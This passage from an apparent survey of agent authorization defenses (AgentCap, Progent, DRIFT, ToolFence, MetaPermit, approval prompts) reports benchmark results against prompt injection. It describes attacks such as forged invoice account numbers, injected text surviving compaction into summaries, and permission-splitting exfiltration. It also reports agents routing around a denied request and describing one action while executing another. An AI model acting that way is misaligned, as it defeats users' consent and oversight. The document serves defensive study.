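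| The token first arrives at 10:20 | Valid | The token has expired |

The signature check stops only the altered token. The other refusals depend on ordinary comparisons and on the list of used identifiers. The enforcement point can delete an identifier once its token has expired, so this list doesn't have to grow forever.

Two copies of a token may also arrive at the same moment, and both could pass unless the software checks the list and adds the identifier in a single indivisible operation. In the tests in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the software rejected all 452 immediate attempts to reuse a single-use token. These tests ran in one process, which is an easier case than a service spread over several servers.

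### Two tokens for one confirmation

Single-use tokens don't prevent every repeated payment. Suppose a user confirms one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply is lost, so the assistant requests the transfer again and the issuer creates a new token with a new identifier. Because the new token hasn't been used, the second transfer also goes through and the user pays twice.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. In their 10,152 trials, where the outcome of an action was uncertain, models from three families frequently repeated the call in an equivalent form. This can happen without an attacker, although one could provoke it.

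Their solution, CapLease, ties the limit to the user's confirmation instead of the token. It keeps a permanent record of the action, the confirmation and the permitted number of executions, b. For each confirmation, it aims to ensure that

issued ≤ b, admitted ≤ b and carried out ≤ b,

where the three quantities count the executions for which CapLease has issued permission, those it has let begin, and those that actually take effect. When the assistant asks again, it gets the existing record back and no new permission. The third limit also requires the bank's cooperation. Every retry has the same key, and the bank has to recognize it and return the earlier result without paying again. If the bank ignores the key, CapLease cannot guarantee a single payment.

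Xu and colleagues also built a version that keeps the permission on a server and sends only a reference to it. This version gave the same protection against repeated payments, so the protection comes from the permanent record, not the token's format. A company that runs the whole application itself may therefore not need tokens that list the permission.

### AgentCap

Encrypted Prompt sets permissions once for each message. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes AgentCap, a system that issues a separate signed permission for each tool call. AgentCap follows the capability idea Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem.

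The developer writes a policy for the application. When the model proposes a tool call, it also selects a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine outside the model checks seven conditions. For example, the policy must allow this tool for this purpose, and sensitive arguments must not come only from untrusted content. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token that specifies the agent, action, resource, session, purpose, expiry and number of calls. A gateway verifies the token before the tool runs.

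The example policy for a bank allows transfers for paying a bill or sending a payment, and each token is valid for one call within 30 seconds. The policy covers the recipient but not the amount, so it would not stop an inflated payment to the right person. The engine checks the recipient before it issues the token, but the token contains neither the recipient nor the amount, so the design relies on trusted software to forward the call with the same arguments. Including the recipient and a maximum amount in the token, as in the invoice example, would let the gateway check both.

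The purpose is fairly weak evidence because the model selects it, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge. If the user wants only a summary, text in the invoice can still mislead the model into selecting "pay bill". The recipient check would stop this payment if the account number appeared only in the untrusted invoice, but in that case it would also stop a payment the user had asked for, as CaMeL's payment rule would.

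Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two models on 949 attack cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another public set of prompt injection attacks.

| Test and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap | Loss of benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
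| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o aimed only to change the model's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and the rest used a value from a field that the policy's author had not marked as untrusted.

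AgentCap clearly stopped most of these attacks, but the results probably overstate how well it would work in a general assistant. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the test's user tasks. For InjecAgent, they also used the test's record of which tool each task legitimately needs. They fixed the policies before the tests and included no rules against particular attack texts, but they knew the user tasks in advance, and the developer of a general assistant doesn't have a list of everything users will ask. The attacks came from the public test sets, so the zeros don't show how AgentCap would perform against an attacker who knew its policy. Each result also comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

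Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Issuing a token took a median of about 67 microseconds and verifying one about 80.

AgentCap's trust score is a greater practical concern. It starts at 0.8 by default and falls to 0.56 after one refused call, while the example policy requires at least 0.8 for a payment. Each normal outcome raises the score t only to t + 0.01(1 − t), so by these figures the assistant would need 79 normal outcomes before it could make another payment. An attacker who provoked a single refusal could block payments until the score recovered.

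### The same limits in OAuth

OAuth's ordinary permissions, called scopes, are too broad to express these limits. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, point out that scopes cannot describe a request such as "transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". Their extension, a published internet standard, adds a structured description of the permission. One example specifies a transfer of €123.50 to Merchant A and the merchant's account number.

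An authorization server gets the user's approval for these details and issues a token for them, and the payment service enforces them. The token can also identify the user and include an expiry time and a transaction number, which gives it nearly all the fields of the invoice token. The example specifies an exact amount, so a payment service would have to define a new field to allow a maximum. The transaction number is for tracing the payment, so the service would also need its own rule against using a token twice.

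Both the token and the request need protection. The request may pass through the user's browser, where somebody could change the payee before the request reaches the server. If this is a concern, the standard requires the application to protect the request, for example by signing it.

Even a detailed request can be too broad by accident. If one entry lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data, it permits all four combinations. An application that only needs to read contacts and change photos has to make two entries. Lodderstedt and colleagues also explain that there is no standard way to tell whether one arbitrary request is broader than another, because each service defines its own fields.

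Surapani and colleagues consider such formats useful but point out that something still has to translate "pay the bill" into the right fields. The July 2026 authorization rules for the Model Context Protocol let an application start with a narrow permission and request a wider one when a call requires it. Surapani and colleagues also note that these rules don't represent the user's task.

### What a valid signature leaves open

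A valid signature shows that a key holder signed a permission. As Surapani and colleagues explain, it doesn't show that a person understood and intended the resulting action. In Encrypted Prompt, an application on the phone chooses the permission, following rules from the developer and the user. In AgentCap, the developer's policy determines it, with a purpose that the model selects. In OAuth, the user approves it on a consent screen. If the wrong permission is chosen, the signature only protects it from alteration.

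The permission may also be too broad. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo. The permission allows up to $1,500, and the assistant finds a flight for $847. An attacker who manipulated the search results could get the assistant to book a $1,450 flight without exceeding the limit. A limit of $847 would prevent this, but nobody knows that figure until the assistant has searched.

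Finally, a sensible permission can still allow a harmful action. Chan acknowledges that if the permissions cover access to private data, the server will also run an injected call that reads that data. Likewise, if a user asks to pay a bill without realising it is fraudulent, a token with the fraudster's account number would pass every check.

### Permitted steps with an unpermitted result

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing an assistant's actions. The table gives them in plain words and applies them to the invoice token.

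| Requirement | Meaning | Invoice token |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | It is possible to trace each call to the person behind it | Names the user, but not the programs in between |
| Explicit delegation | The permission states its limits in a form that software can check | Met |
| Narrowing | Nobody passes on more authority than they received | Needs a further check if one agent passes the token to another |
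| Aggregation bounds | There are limits on what permitted calls achieve or reveal together | Limits this payment only |
| Time limits | Authority ends with the task, or when the user withdraws it | Expires, but cancellation needs a separate check |
| Runtime enforcement | Independent software checks every call before it runs | Met if there is no other route to the bank |
| Audit | There is a record that an attacker cannot secretly change | Useful evidence, if somebody stores it securely |

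They then rated how well ten types of mechanism meet each requirement. Aggregation bounds were the only requirement that no mechanism met more than partially, and better signatures cannot solve this problem. The ratings are two authors' judgements and apply only to the literature they reviewed.

Some accumulated effects are easy to limit. If an assistant obtains 50 valid tokens for €480 each, it can spend €24,000. The enforcement point can prevent this by keeping a running total for the day and refusing any payment that would take it over a set limit.

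Information is harder to control because several harmless facts can reveal a sensitive one. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts, and infers a relationship that none of them discloses alone. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) expresses the problem as

r = f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ),

where a person may access each source d, but it is unclear whether she may have the result r. The paper cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking parts which together violate a company's policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

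AgentCap addresses part of this problem by forbidding an agent to hold certain pairs of permissions in one session, such as access to sensitive data and a way to send messages outside the company. Because the rule is fixed, it could also stop a customer from getting her own records by email. If an expired token no longer counts towards a pair, an assistant could read the data, wait 30 seconds for the token to expire, and then get permission to send the data.

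A check that keeps a record of earlier steps can do better. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose actions were each permitted but could together exceed what the user had consented to. This happened in 22 of 60 runs. Checking each action against the user's intent made no measurable difference, but a check that accounted for the actions' combined effect prevented all such violations.

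However, Pandey and colleagues also prove that a record of one run is not always enough. In their example, a user asks an assistant to arrange a meeting and lets it share when she is free, but not why she is busy. Suppose that in two otherwise identical weeks, one busy hour is an ordinary meeting in the first and a confidential job interview in the second. If the assistant offers different times because of this, its offers reveal something about the interview. The rule that it breaks is

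if q = q′ and D(c) = D(c′), then o = o′,

where q is the request, c the contents of the calendar, D(c) the part that the assistant may reveal, and o the times it offers. The primed symbols refer to the second week.

Each offer is acceptable on its own, since the user is free at those times. The violation appears only when somebody compares the two weeks. A check that looks at one run at a time and never blocks an acceptable one will therefore miss every violation of this kind, whatever model or method it uses. It could block all offers once the assistant has read the reasons, but then the assistant could not arrange the meeting. Comparing many runs can reveal the pattern, but only statistically, because a model's answers also vary by chance.

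A simpler option in this case is to have the calendar tool return only free and busy times, so the assistant never receives the reasons and cannot reveal them.

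## Permissions derived from the request and revised during the task

A signature protects a permission from alteration, but something still has to turn "pay the bill in the attached invoice" into a payee, a maximum amount and a list of tools. A developer cannot do this in advance for every request. Several recent systems have a language model read the request and write a policy for that task. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the policy. The model may misread the request, but it writes the first policy before the assistant opens anything an attacker could have written.

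### From a request to a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses such policies as lists of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. The software applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it gives the assistant the reason and restates the user's task, so the assistant can try another way.

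For the invoice, the first policy could allow the assistant only to open the attached file, because the account number and amount are still unknown. After the assistant has read the invoice, the policy needs a second rule.

| Tool | First policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Only the attached invoice | Only the attached invoice |
| Make a payment | Blocked | Only to the account number on the invoice, at most €480 |
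| Everything else | Blocked | Blocked |

The revised policy would block a payment to any other account, and also a payment of €4,800. It would not stop the assistant from paying the same bill twice, because Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of a single call, and both payments have the same arguments. The model could remove the payment rule after the first payment, but nothing forces it to.

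In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary code checks each call the assistant proposes. After a permitted call has run, a model decides whether the policy may need a change. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result, so text in the invoice cannot influence that decision. Opening an invoice may well reveal something the policy should include, but sending an email rarely does. If a change seems necessary, the model then reads the result and the current policy, and writes a new policy.

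### Expansions and narrowings

In that last step, the model that writes the policy reads text an attacker may have written. Progent therefore compares the old policy with the new one, using an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

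which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Shi and colleagues call this a narrowing. Any other change is an expansion, even if it also removes some permissions, and it needs approval. The developer can route expansions to a person, decide them by a rule for each tool, or accept or refuse them all automatically. Between approvals, the assistant's permissions can only shrink, whatever the model writes.

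An example from Shi and colleagues shows why automatic narrowing is useful. A user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list in an email, and the list says to post a summary to her on Slack. After approval, the policy allows Slack messages to anyone. Once the assistant looks up her Slack name, alice, Progent limits messages to that name without asking for approval again.

The same mechanism can go wrong with the invoice. In the table, the payment rule is an expansion, so a user who reviews expansions would see the account number before any money moved. But suppose the model's first policy had allowed payments to any account, because the user had asked for a payment. Adding the account number and the €480 limit would then be a narrowing, which Progent would apply without approval. If the invoice is forged, the policy would now permit a payment to the fraudster and block one to the engineer.

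Progent's guarantee would still hold, because the broad first policy already allowed payments to the fraudster. The guarantee limits how far permissions can grow, so its value depends on how narrow they were at the start or at the last approval.

### Progent's results

With GPT-4o as both the assistant and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a test with ten simulated agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The assistant completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

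Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would not have to approve many. In the main tests, however, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate is impressive under this condition, but it is weak evidence about the solver. Every expansion took effect regardless of the solver's verdict, so the rate mainly measures how rarely GPT-4o wrote a permission that the attacker could use.

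They also tested a careful reviewer, who checked the first policy and every expansion, and no attack succeeded. This result depends on their assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any malicious address. A user who has never seen the engineer's account number could not easily tell which addresses to reject.

Three further attacks, one using an automated tool that adapts its text, targeted the policy updates and raised attack success only slightly. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the assistant towards a different legitimate hotel, because limits on tool calls cannot prevent such steering.

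Progent did less well in *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 30.7% of cases without a defence and in 9.4% with Progent. On ASB, 15.8% of attacks succeeded against Progent. The smaller model may explain part of the gap, and Li and colleagues were comparing Progent with a competing defence of their own. Even so, the result suggests that the 1.0% may not hold in other set-ups.

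### What it costs to keep the first policy

An application could avoid the risk of revision by never changing the first policy. Conseca, a system by Tsai and Bagdasarian, comes close to this. According to Ma and colleagues, it generates a policy for each task from trusted context only, so nothing the assistant reads later can influence what it may do. They report that Conseca completed 60% of 20 Linux tasks, which measures usefulness, not security.

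A policy that is never updated from outside data will block legitimate steps that only outside data can reveal, such as reading the crash log in the earlier example. If the policy is updated from outside data, an attacker who can write some of that data can influence the policy. Li and colleagues measured both effects in their tests of DRIFT.

DRIFT has three parts, each of which uses a language model. The planner reads only the user's request and writes the expected sequence of tool calls, with a checklist of arguments for each. The validator allows calls outside this plan if they only read data. If an unplanned call would change data or contact somebody outside, a model judges whether it fits the user's request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan, and otherwise it asks the user. The isolator reads every tool result and masks instructions that conflict with the request before the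 result enters the assistant's memory.

Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an assistant with GPT-4o-mini and tested each version on AgentDojo. They treated every question to the user as a refusal.

| Parts in use | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
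| All three | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan prevented most attacks but lowered the assistant's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 20 percentage points. The validator recovered about 15 of those points, while attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.4%. Fixed and revisable policies did about equally well on plans of one or two calls, but revisable policies did better starting at three calls. Since most AgentDojo tasks are short, a fixed policy would probably reduce completion more on longer tasks.

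A fixed initial policy interfered with tasks much less in Progent's tests than in DRIFT's. It reduced attack success to 2.5% with no clear drop in completed tasks. One likely reason is that Shi and colleagues always allowed harmless read-only tools on AgentDojo, whereas DRIFT's planner also fixes the order of the calls. Revising the policy during the task lowered attack success further, to 1.0%, because most of Progent's updates removed permissions. The risk comes from updates that add permissions, and a system can learn a good deal from outside data without adding any.

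DRIFT's isolator reduced attack success below the fixed plan's rate, but it has to read the attacker's text. Two attacks aimed at it raised the rate only from 1.4% to about 2%. The validator allows reads without checking them, which is harder to defend in general. Reading a confidential file does no damage by itself, but it gives the assistant something to leak through a call that the plan already permits.

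### Permissions that name a source

The first policy in the invoice table could not include payments because nobody knew the account number yet. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gets around this by specifying where the number must come from. A compiler, a language model that sees only the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions, writes a set of permissions. Each permission covers one tool, limits how often the assistant may use it, and states a source for every sensitive argument. The value must appear in the request or come from a specified field in the result of a specified tool. The assistant may choose the remaining arguments freely.

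A permission for the invoice could then read "one payment, to the account number in the attached file". In a similar case from the ToolFence paper, a user asks the assistant to pay the recipient named in a bill, and a message from elsewhere supplies a different account number. The tool and amount are right, but the payment fails because the account number did not come from the bill. Ordinary code makes this check, and the one-use limit also prevents a second payment.

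The ROPE defence follows the related principle that arguments must trace back to the user. If the user had to type every value herself, this principle would block the invoice payment, as CaMeL's payment rule does. ToolFence also allows the number to come from a document she named in her request. This makes the payment possible, but a forged invoice would pass too, because the fraudster's number does come from the attached file.

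If the assistant needs a tool that the permissions don't cover, ToolFence records the proposed call and sends it to a reviewer, a second isolated model. If the reviewer approves, ToolFence adds a permission for this task, and the assistant has to propose the call again and pass the ordinary check. ToolFence also stores the form of the permission without its values, for example "a payment whose payee and amount both come from the user's request". In a later session, it can apply this form to a different payee without consulting the reviewer.

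Li and colleagues tested what each part contributes on ASB, with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Version of ToolFence | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| Complete | 44.3% | 5.1% |
| Without required sources for arguments | 45.0% | 24.0% |
| Without new permissions during the task | 35.8% | 4.8% |

The required sources account for much of the protection. Granting new permissions during the task helped the assistant complete considerably more tasks and had almost no effect on attack success. This is a better trade-off than DRIFT's validator achieved, although the models, tests and attacks differed. The ASB attacks were also general, whereas an attacker who knew about the reviewer would try to make a harmful step look necessary.

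AgentLAB, a test of long tasks, includes attacks that spread their text over several records, so that the harmful step seems to follow from earlier legitimate ones. With Qwen3-max, these attacks succeeded in 76.3% of cases without a defence and in 29.4% with ToolFence. Li and colleagues attribute part of the remaining success to reviewers that approved overly broad permissions, so attackers did exploit the revision of permissions.

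Another failure came from the user's request, which in one AgentDojo task gives the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. ToolFence accepts the number because it comes from the user, and any check on where values come from would accept it too.

### Fixed rules with changing answers

In MetaPermit, a system by Ma and colleagues, a model answers five multiple-choice questions about each tool call. The system's rules never change, but it adapts to the task because the answers do. To answer, the model reads the user's request, the tool's description, the call's arguments and the results of all earlier tool calls. Outside text therefore reaches the model directly, though the model can respond only by choosing from a short list of answers.

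Ma and colleagues tested this restriction by giving the model 95 malicious calls, along with text that disclosed the questions and the rule for allowing a call and pushed the model to answer favourably. The text changed the answer about risk in 16.8% of cases, but none of the calls went through because the model still identified a mismatch between the request and the tool or its arguments. This result is encouraging, but the test used one prepared text, not one that an attacker kept adjusting.

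MetaPermit's decisions are also less consistent than the fixed rules might suggest. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 calls 20 times with identical information. MetaPermit reached the same decision all 20 times for only 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for a model that only answered "allow" or "deny". On average, 90% of the decisions on a call agreed with the most common one, so many of the inconsistent calls probably had only a few differing decisions. Still, a user or an attacker may get a refused request allowed by repeating it.

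### What each deciding component reads

The systems differ most in how much outside text reaches the component that grants a permission. The table lists this amount and the main result for each system.

| System | What the deciding component reads | Test and model | Attack success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The request, the tools, the latest call and its result, and the current policy; the solver then compares the two policies | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% |
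| Conseca | Trusted context only | 20 Linux tasks | 60% of tasks completed; no attack figure |
| DRIFT | The request and the unplanned call, with tool results masked beforehand | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 1.4% |
| ToolFence | The compiler reads the request and reviewed tool descriptions; the reviewer reads the proposed call | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% |
| MetaPermit | The request, the tool, the arguments and all earlier tool results | AgentDojo and its extension AgentDyn, Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0% |

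The rates in the last column can't be used to rank the systems, because their designers used different models and attacks, and the rates without a defence already range from 21% to 40%. A low rate also doesn't mean that an assistant remains useful. ToolFence lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by only 2 percentage points, from 66.3% to 64.3%. With MetaPermit, the completion rate under attack fell from 62.4% to 50.1%, mostly because of the more open-ended tasks in AgentDyn.

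### Showing the judge only the change

Xiang and colleagues doubt that rules can always decide whether to expand permissions during a task. They accept that a language model will sometimes have to judge, but want to restrict both what it sees and what it decides. The model would receive a short, structured description of the proposed change instead of the documents that led to it, and would answer one narrow question, such as whether the change is malicious.

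For the invoice, the description could consist of the user's request, the new permission (one payment of up to €480), and the account number with its source (the attached file). An instruction elsewhere in the invoice would never reach the judge. Xiang and colleagues add that researchers could train a model much more reliably for this one kind of input than for arbitrary text.

Xiang and colleagues criticize Progent because it gives unrestricted tool results to the model that revises the policy. The current version of Progent partly addresses this with a solver that detects when a policy has expanded, so a misled model cannot add a permission without approval. But whoever approves the expansion still has to judge whether it is legitimate. Xiang and colleagues also expect that an attacker could mislead DRIFT's validator by steering the calls it receives, even after the isolator has removed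 the attacker's text.

The restricted judge is a proposed direction for research, and the description of the architecture includes no test of it. ToolFence provides indirect evidence because its reviewer works similarly. The reviewer receives the tool, the exact arguments and the stage of the task, and the results on ASB suggest that such a reviewer can restore useful permissions without admitting many more attacks. A direct test would compare such a reviewer with one that also reads the original documents, but the ToolFence experiments did not make this comparison.

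An attacker can still influence a structured description through fields that contain free text, such as a file name or a payment reference. The developer can leave these fields out, but the judge then has less information. An account number from a forged invoice also looks just like a genuine one. The judge can decide whether a payment belongs to this task, but it needs a trusted record of the engineer's account to tell whether the number is his.

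### After the conversation has been summarized

All these systems depend on identifying which text is the user's request, and in long conversations they may no longer be able to. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches the limit, the application has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction.

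In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two programming assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the application inserted the resulting summary as a user message, where a system like Progent looks for the request. But the summary covers everything in the earlier conversation, including documents and any text that an attacker put in them.

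In one example, a user asks a banking assistant how much she spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because her question doesn't authorize one. A later summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. When Progent derives its next policy from this summary, it allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account. Progent enforces this policy correctly, but the policy no longer reflects what the user asked for.

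The failure affects a modified version of Progent. The original derives its policy once per session, and Fei and colleagues changed it to derive a new one for each request. With the original, the assistant completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 after the change. An assistant that handles several requests in one session therefore needs something like the modified version.

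The position of the summary affected whether the attack worked. When the summary took the place of the user's request, the new policy allowed the attacker's transfer in 17 of 30 cases. When the same kind of text appeared as a tool result, the policy allowed the transfer in none of 28. In complete runs with a small summarizing model, attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases after compaction, compared with 33 without Progent, so compaction removed almost all of Progent's protection.

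Better summaries help against some attacks. The policy named the attacker's account in 7 of 230 cases when the summary marked that account as suspicious, and in 349 of 536 cases when it did not. The strongest current models usually mark injected instructions, but they rarely mark false information that contains no instruction.

Fei and colleagues tested whether a notice could change which account a policy allows an assistant to pay. In their test, the user had stated her payee's account herself, a notice gave a different account as plain information, and she later asked the assistant to pay the rent. Policies based on a leading model's summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed that payment.

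Leaving the attacker's account number out of the summary is not a reliable fix either. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the account number, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer because they didn't restrict the payee.

Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on what any system can achieve from the text alone. It uses the total variation distance, the measure from the earlier argument about separating instructions and data. Let p_L be the probability that the policy accepts a value from a record when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

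p_L − p_A ≤ TV,

where TV measures how far the texts the system reads differ between the two cases. If an attacker imitates a genuine notice perfectly, TV is zero and the system must accept both equally often. A better summarizer cannot change this, because the missing information is who wrote the text.

The fix is to give the assistant and the model that writes the policy different inputs. The assistant still continues from the summary. The policy-writing model receives only the user's messages, word for word, and the results of any tools the developer has designated as trusted.

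Software attaches a message authentication code to each of these items when it arrives. During compaction, it copies the items unchanged and adds another code for the whole list in order. Before passing the list on, it checks that every item is genuine, that the order is right and that none is missing. The check for missing items matters if, for example, the user asked for a payment and then cancelled it, because an attacker would benefit from removing the cancellation. If any check fails, the new policy permits nothing.

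In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs with this fix, none of the attacker's actions succeeded, and the fix also withstood eight attacks designed to defeat it. An attacker who can damage the stored messages can still stop the assistant from working but cannot gain a permission that way. Text that the user pastes into her message counts as hers.

The fix also protects only what the user specified. If she typed the engineer's account number, no later document can replace it in the policy. But if she wrote only "pay the bill in the attached invoice", her authenticated words contain no account number, and the system is no better at telling a forged invoice from a genuine one than it was before the summary.

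## Asking a person before the action

The user can sometimes recognize a forged account number when software cannot, because she may remember the engineer's bank from an earlier bill, or she can phone him. An application can therefore pause before a tool call and ask her to approve it. This is per-request authorization by a person, and it is common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval during the task.

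### What the answer permits

The developer has to decide which actions need the user's confirmation. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a service for scientific computing whose coding agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. The agents need confirmation to submit a workflow or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because some files there control the agents' own permissions.

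Approval prompts also vary in the information they show. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus by default ask only whether to allow the action, without context. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

Finally, an answer can apply once or for longer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that the programming assistants Copilot CLI and Codex let the user approve one action or grant a broader permission for the session or beyond. These choices matter a great deal for the heating engineer's invoice.

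| What the user approves | What her answer permits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool, for this session | Any payment until the session ends | Wrong payee, wrong amount, a second payment |
| The payment tool, once | Any one payment | Wrong payee or wrong amount |
| €480 from her household account to the account number on the invoice, once | That payment only | The invoice is forged and she doesn't notice |

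Even the last question helps only if the screen gives her enough information to answer it. An account number alone means little to most people. The application could add that the number comes from the attached invoice and differs from the one she paid last year.

A refusal needs a clear scope too. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to finish the task after the user denies a request. If the user refuses a payment through the banking tool, the software should also block the same payment through the bank's website.

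### When to ask for proof of identity

A "yes" shows that somebody approved the action, but not that they were authorized to approve it. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. A thief with the user's unlocked phone could confirm a payment in the same way.

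Asking for fresh proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a password, makes sense when the action could do serious harm and someone other than the owner could answer the approval request. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes this for highly sensitive decisions, in place of a yes-or-no prompt. It would suit a payment to a new account, but not sorting invoices into folders.

European payment rules go further, as Kodathala and colleagues explain. The code that authorizes a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code. Like the signed invoice token, the code covers only the stated payee and amount, so it cannot show that the invoice is genuine.

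### Two requests that only the user can settle

Some questions would remain even if the model never made a mistake. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarize all urgent emails in her inbox. "Urgent" could mean that an email mentions a deadline within 24 hours, or that it has a particular label. The assistant can't tell from the emails which she means. A wrong guess does little harm in a summary, but it matters more if the assistant may also reply to urgent emails, because anyone can write "urgent" in a subject line.

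In the paper's other example, a developer asks a programming assistant to look into a bug report and propose a fix. One of the report's steps for reproducing the bug is to download a program from the internet and run it. This step is relevant to the task, so a check on relevance alone would allow it. But a stranger may have written the report, and the program could steal passwords or change the code. Whether "look into this" covers running a stranger's program depends on the developer or her company's rules. She might also allow it only on an isolated machine without passwords, but a yes-or-no prompt doesn't offer that option.

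Xiang and colleagues suggest asking such questions at the start where possible, and learning from the answers as a new human assistant would. The developer could state her rule about outside code before the assistant opens the report. Learning from past approvals is riskier. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, and that a tool should not assume the person wants to allow the same action in future.

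### Habitual approval

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless.

In Anthropic's comparison, as the website Hyrax reports it, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic makes the classifier, and testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

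The decline also affects whether a question is worth asking. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments, allowing everything cost €10,000, or €10 per payment. A user who catches 17% of the bad payments saves €1.70 per question, and one who catches 5% saves €0.50. If each answer costs her €1 in time, asking about every payment is worthwhile at 17% but not at 5%. These catch rates come from programming commands, so the sums are only an illustration. But they suggest that questions about harmless actions make the other questions less useful, because the user pays less attention to the important ones.

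Some users turn off approval prompts, and some prompts tell the user too little about the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

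Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently rather than simply less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Relying on interruption can work for code edits, which a developer can usually undo. It works poorly for payments, because the money may be gone before the user intervenes.

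### When the approved action is not the one that runs

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing if the screen is inaccurate. In many programming assistants, the agent writes the description of the action that the user approves. An agent that has followed an injected instruction can describe a harmless action and carry out another. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, names the missing property consent integrity and gives four conditions for it:

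1. Software outside the agent produces the description from the actual action.
2. The description includes every fact relevant to security, such as where data will go.
3. The agent can neither alter the screen nor answer for the user.
4. Only the action she approved can run.

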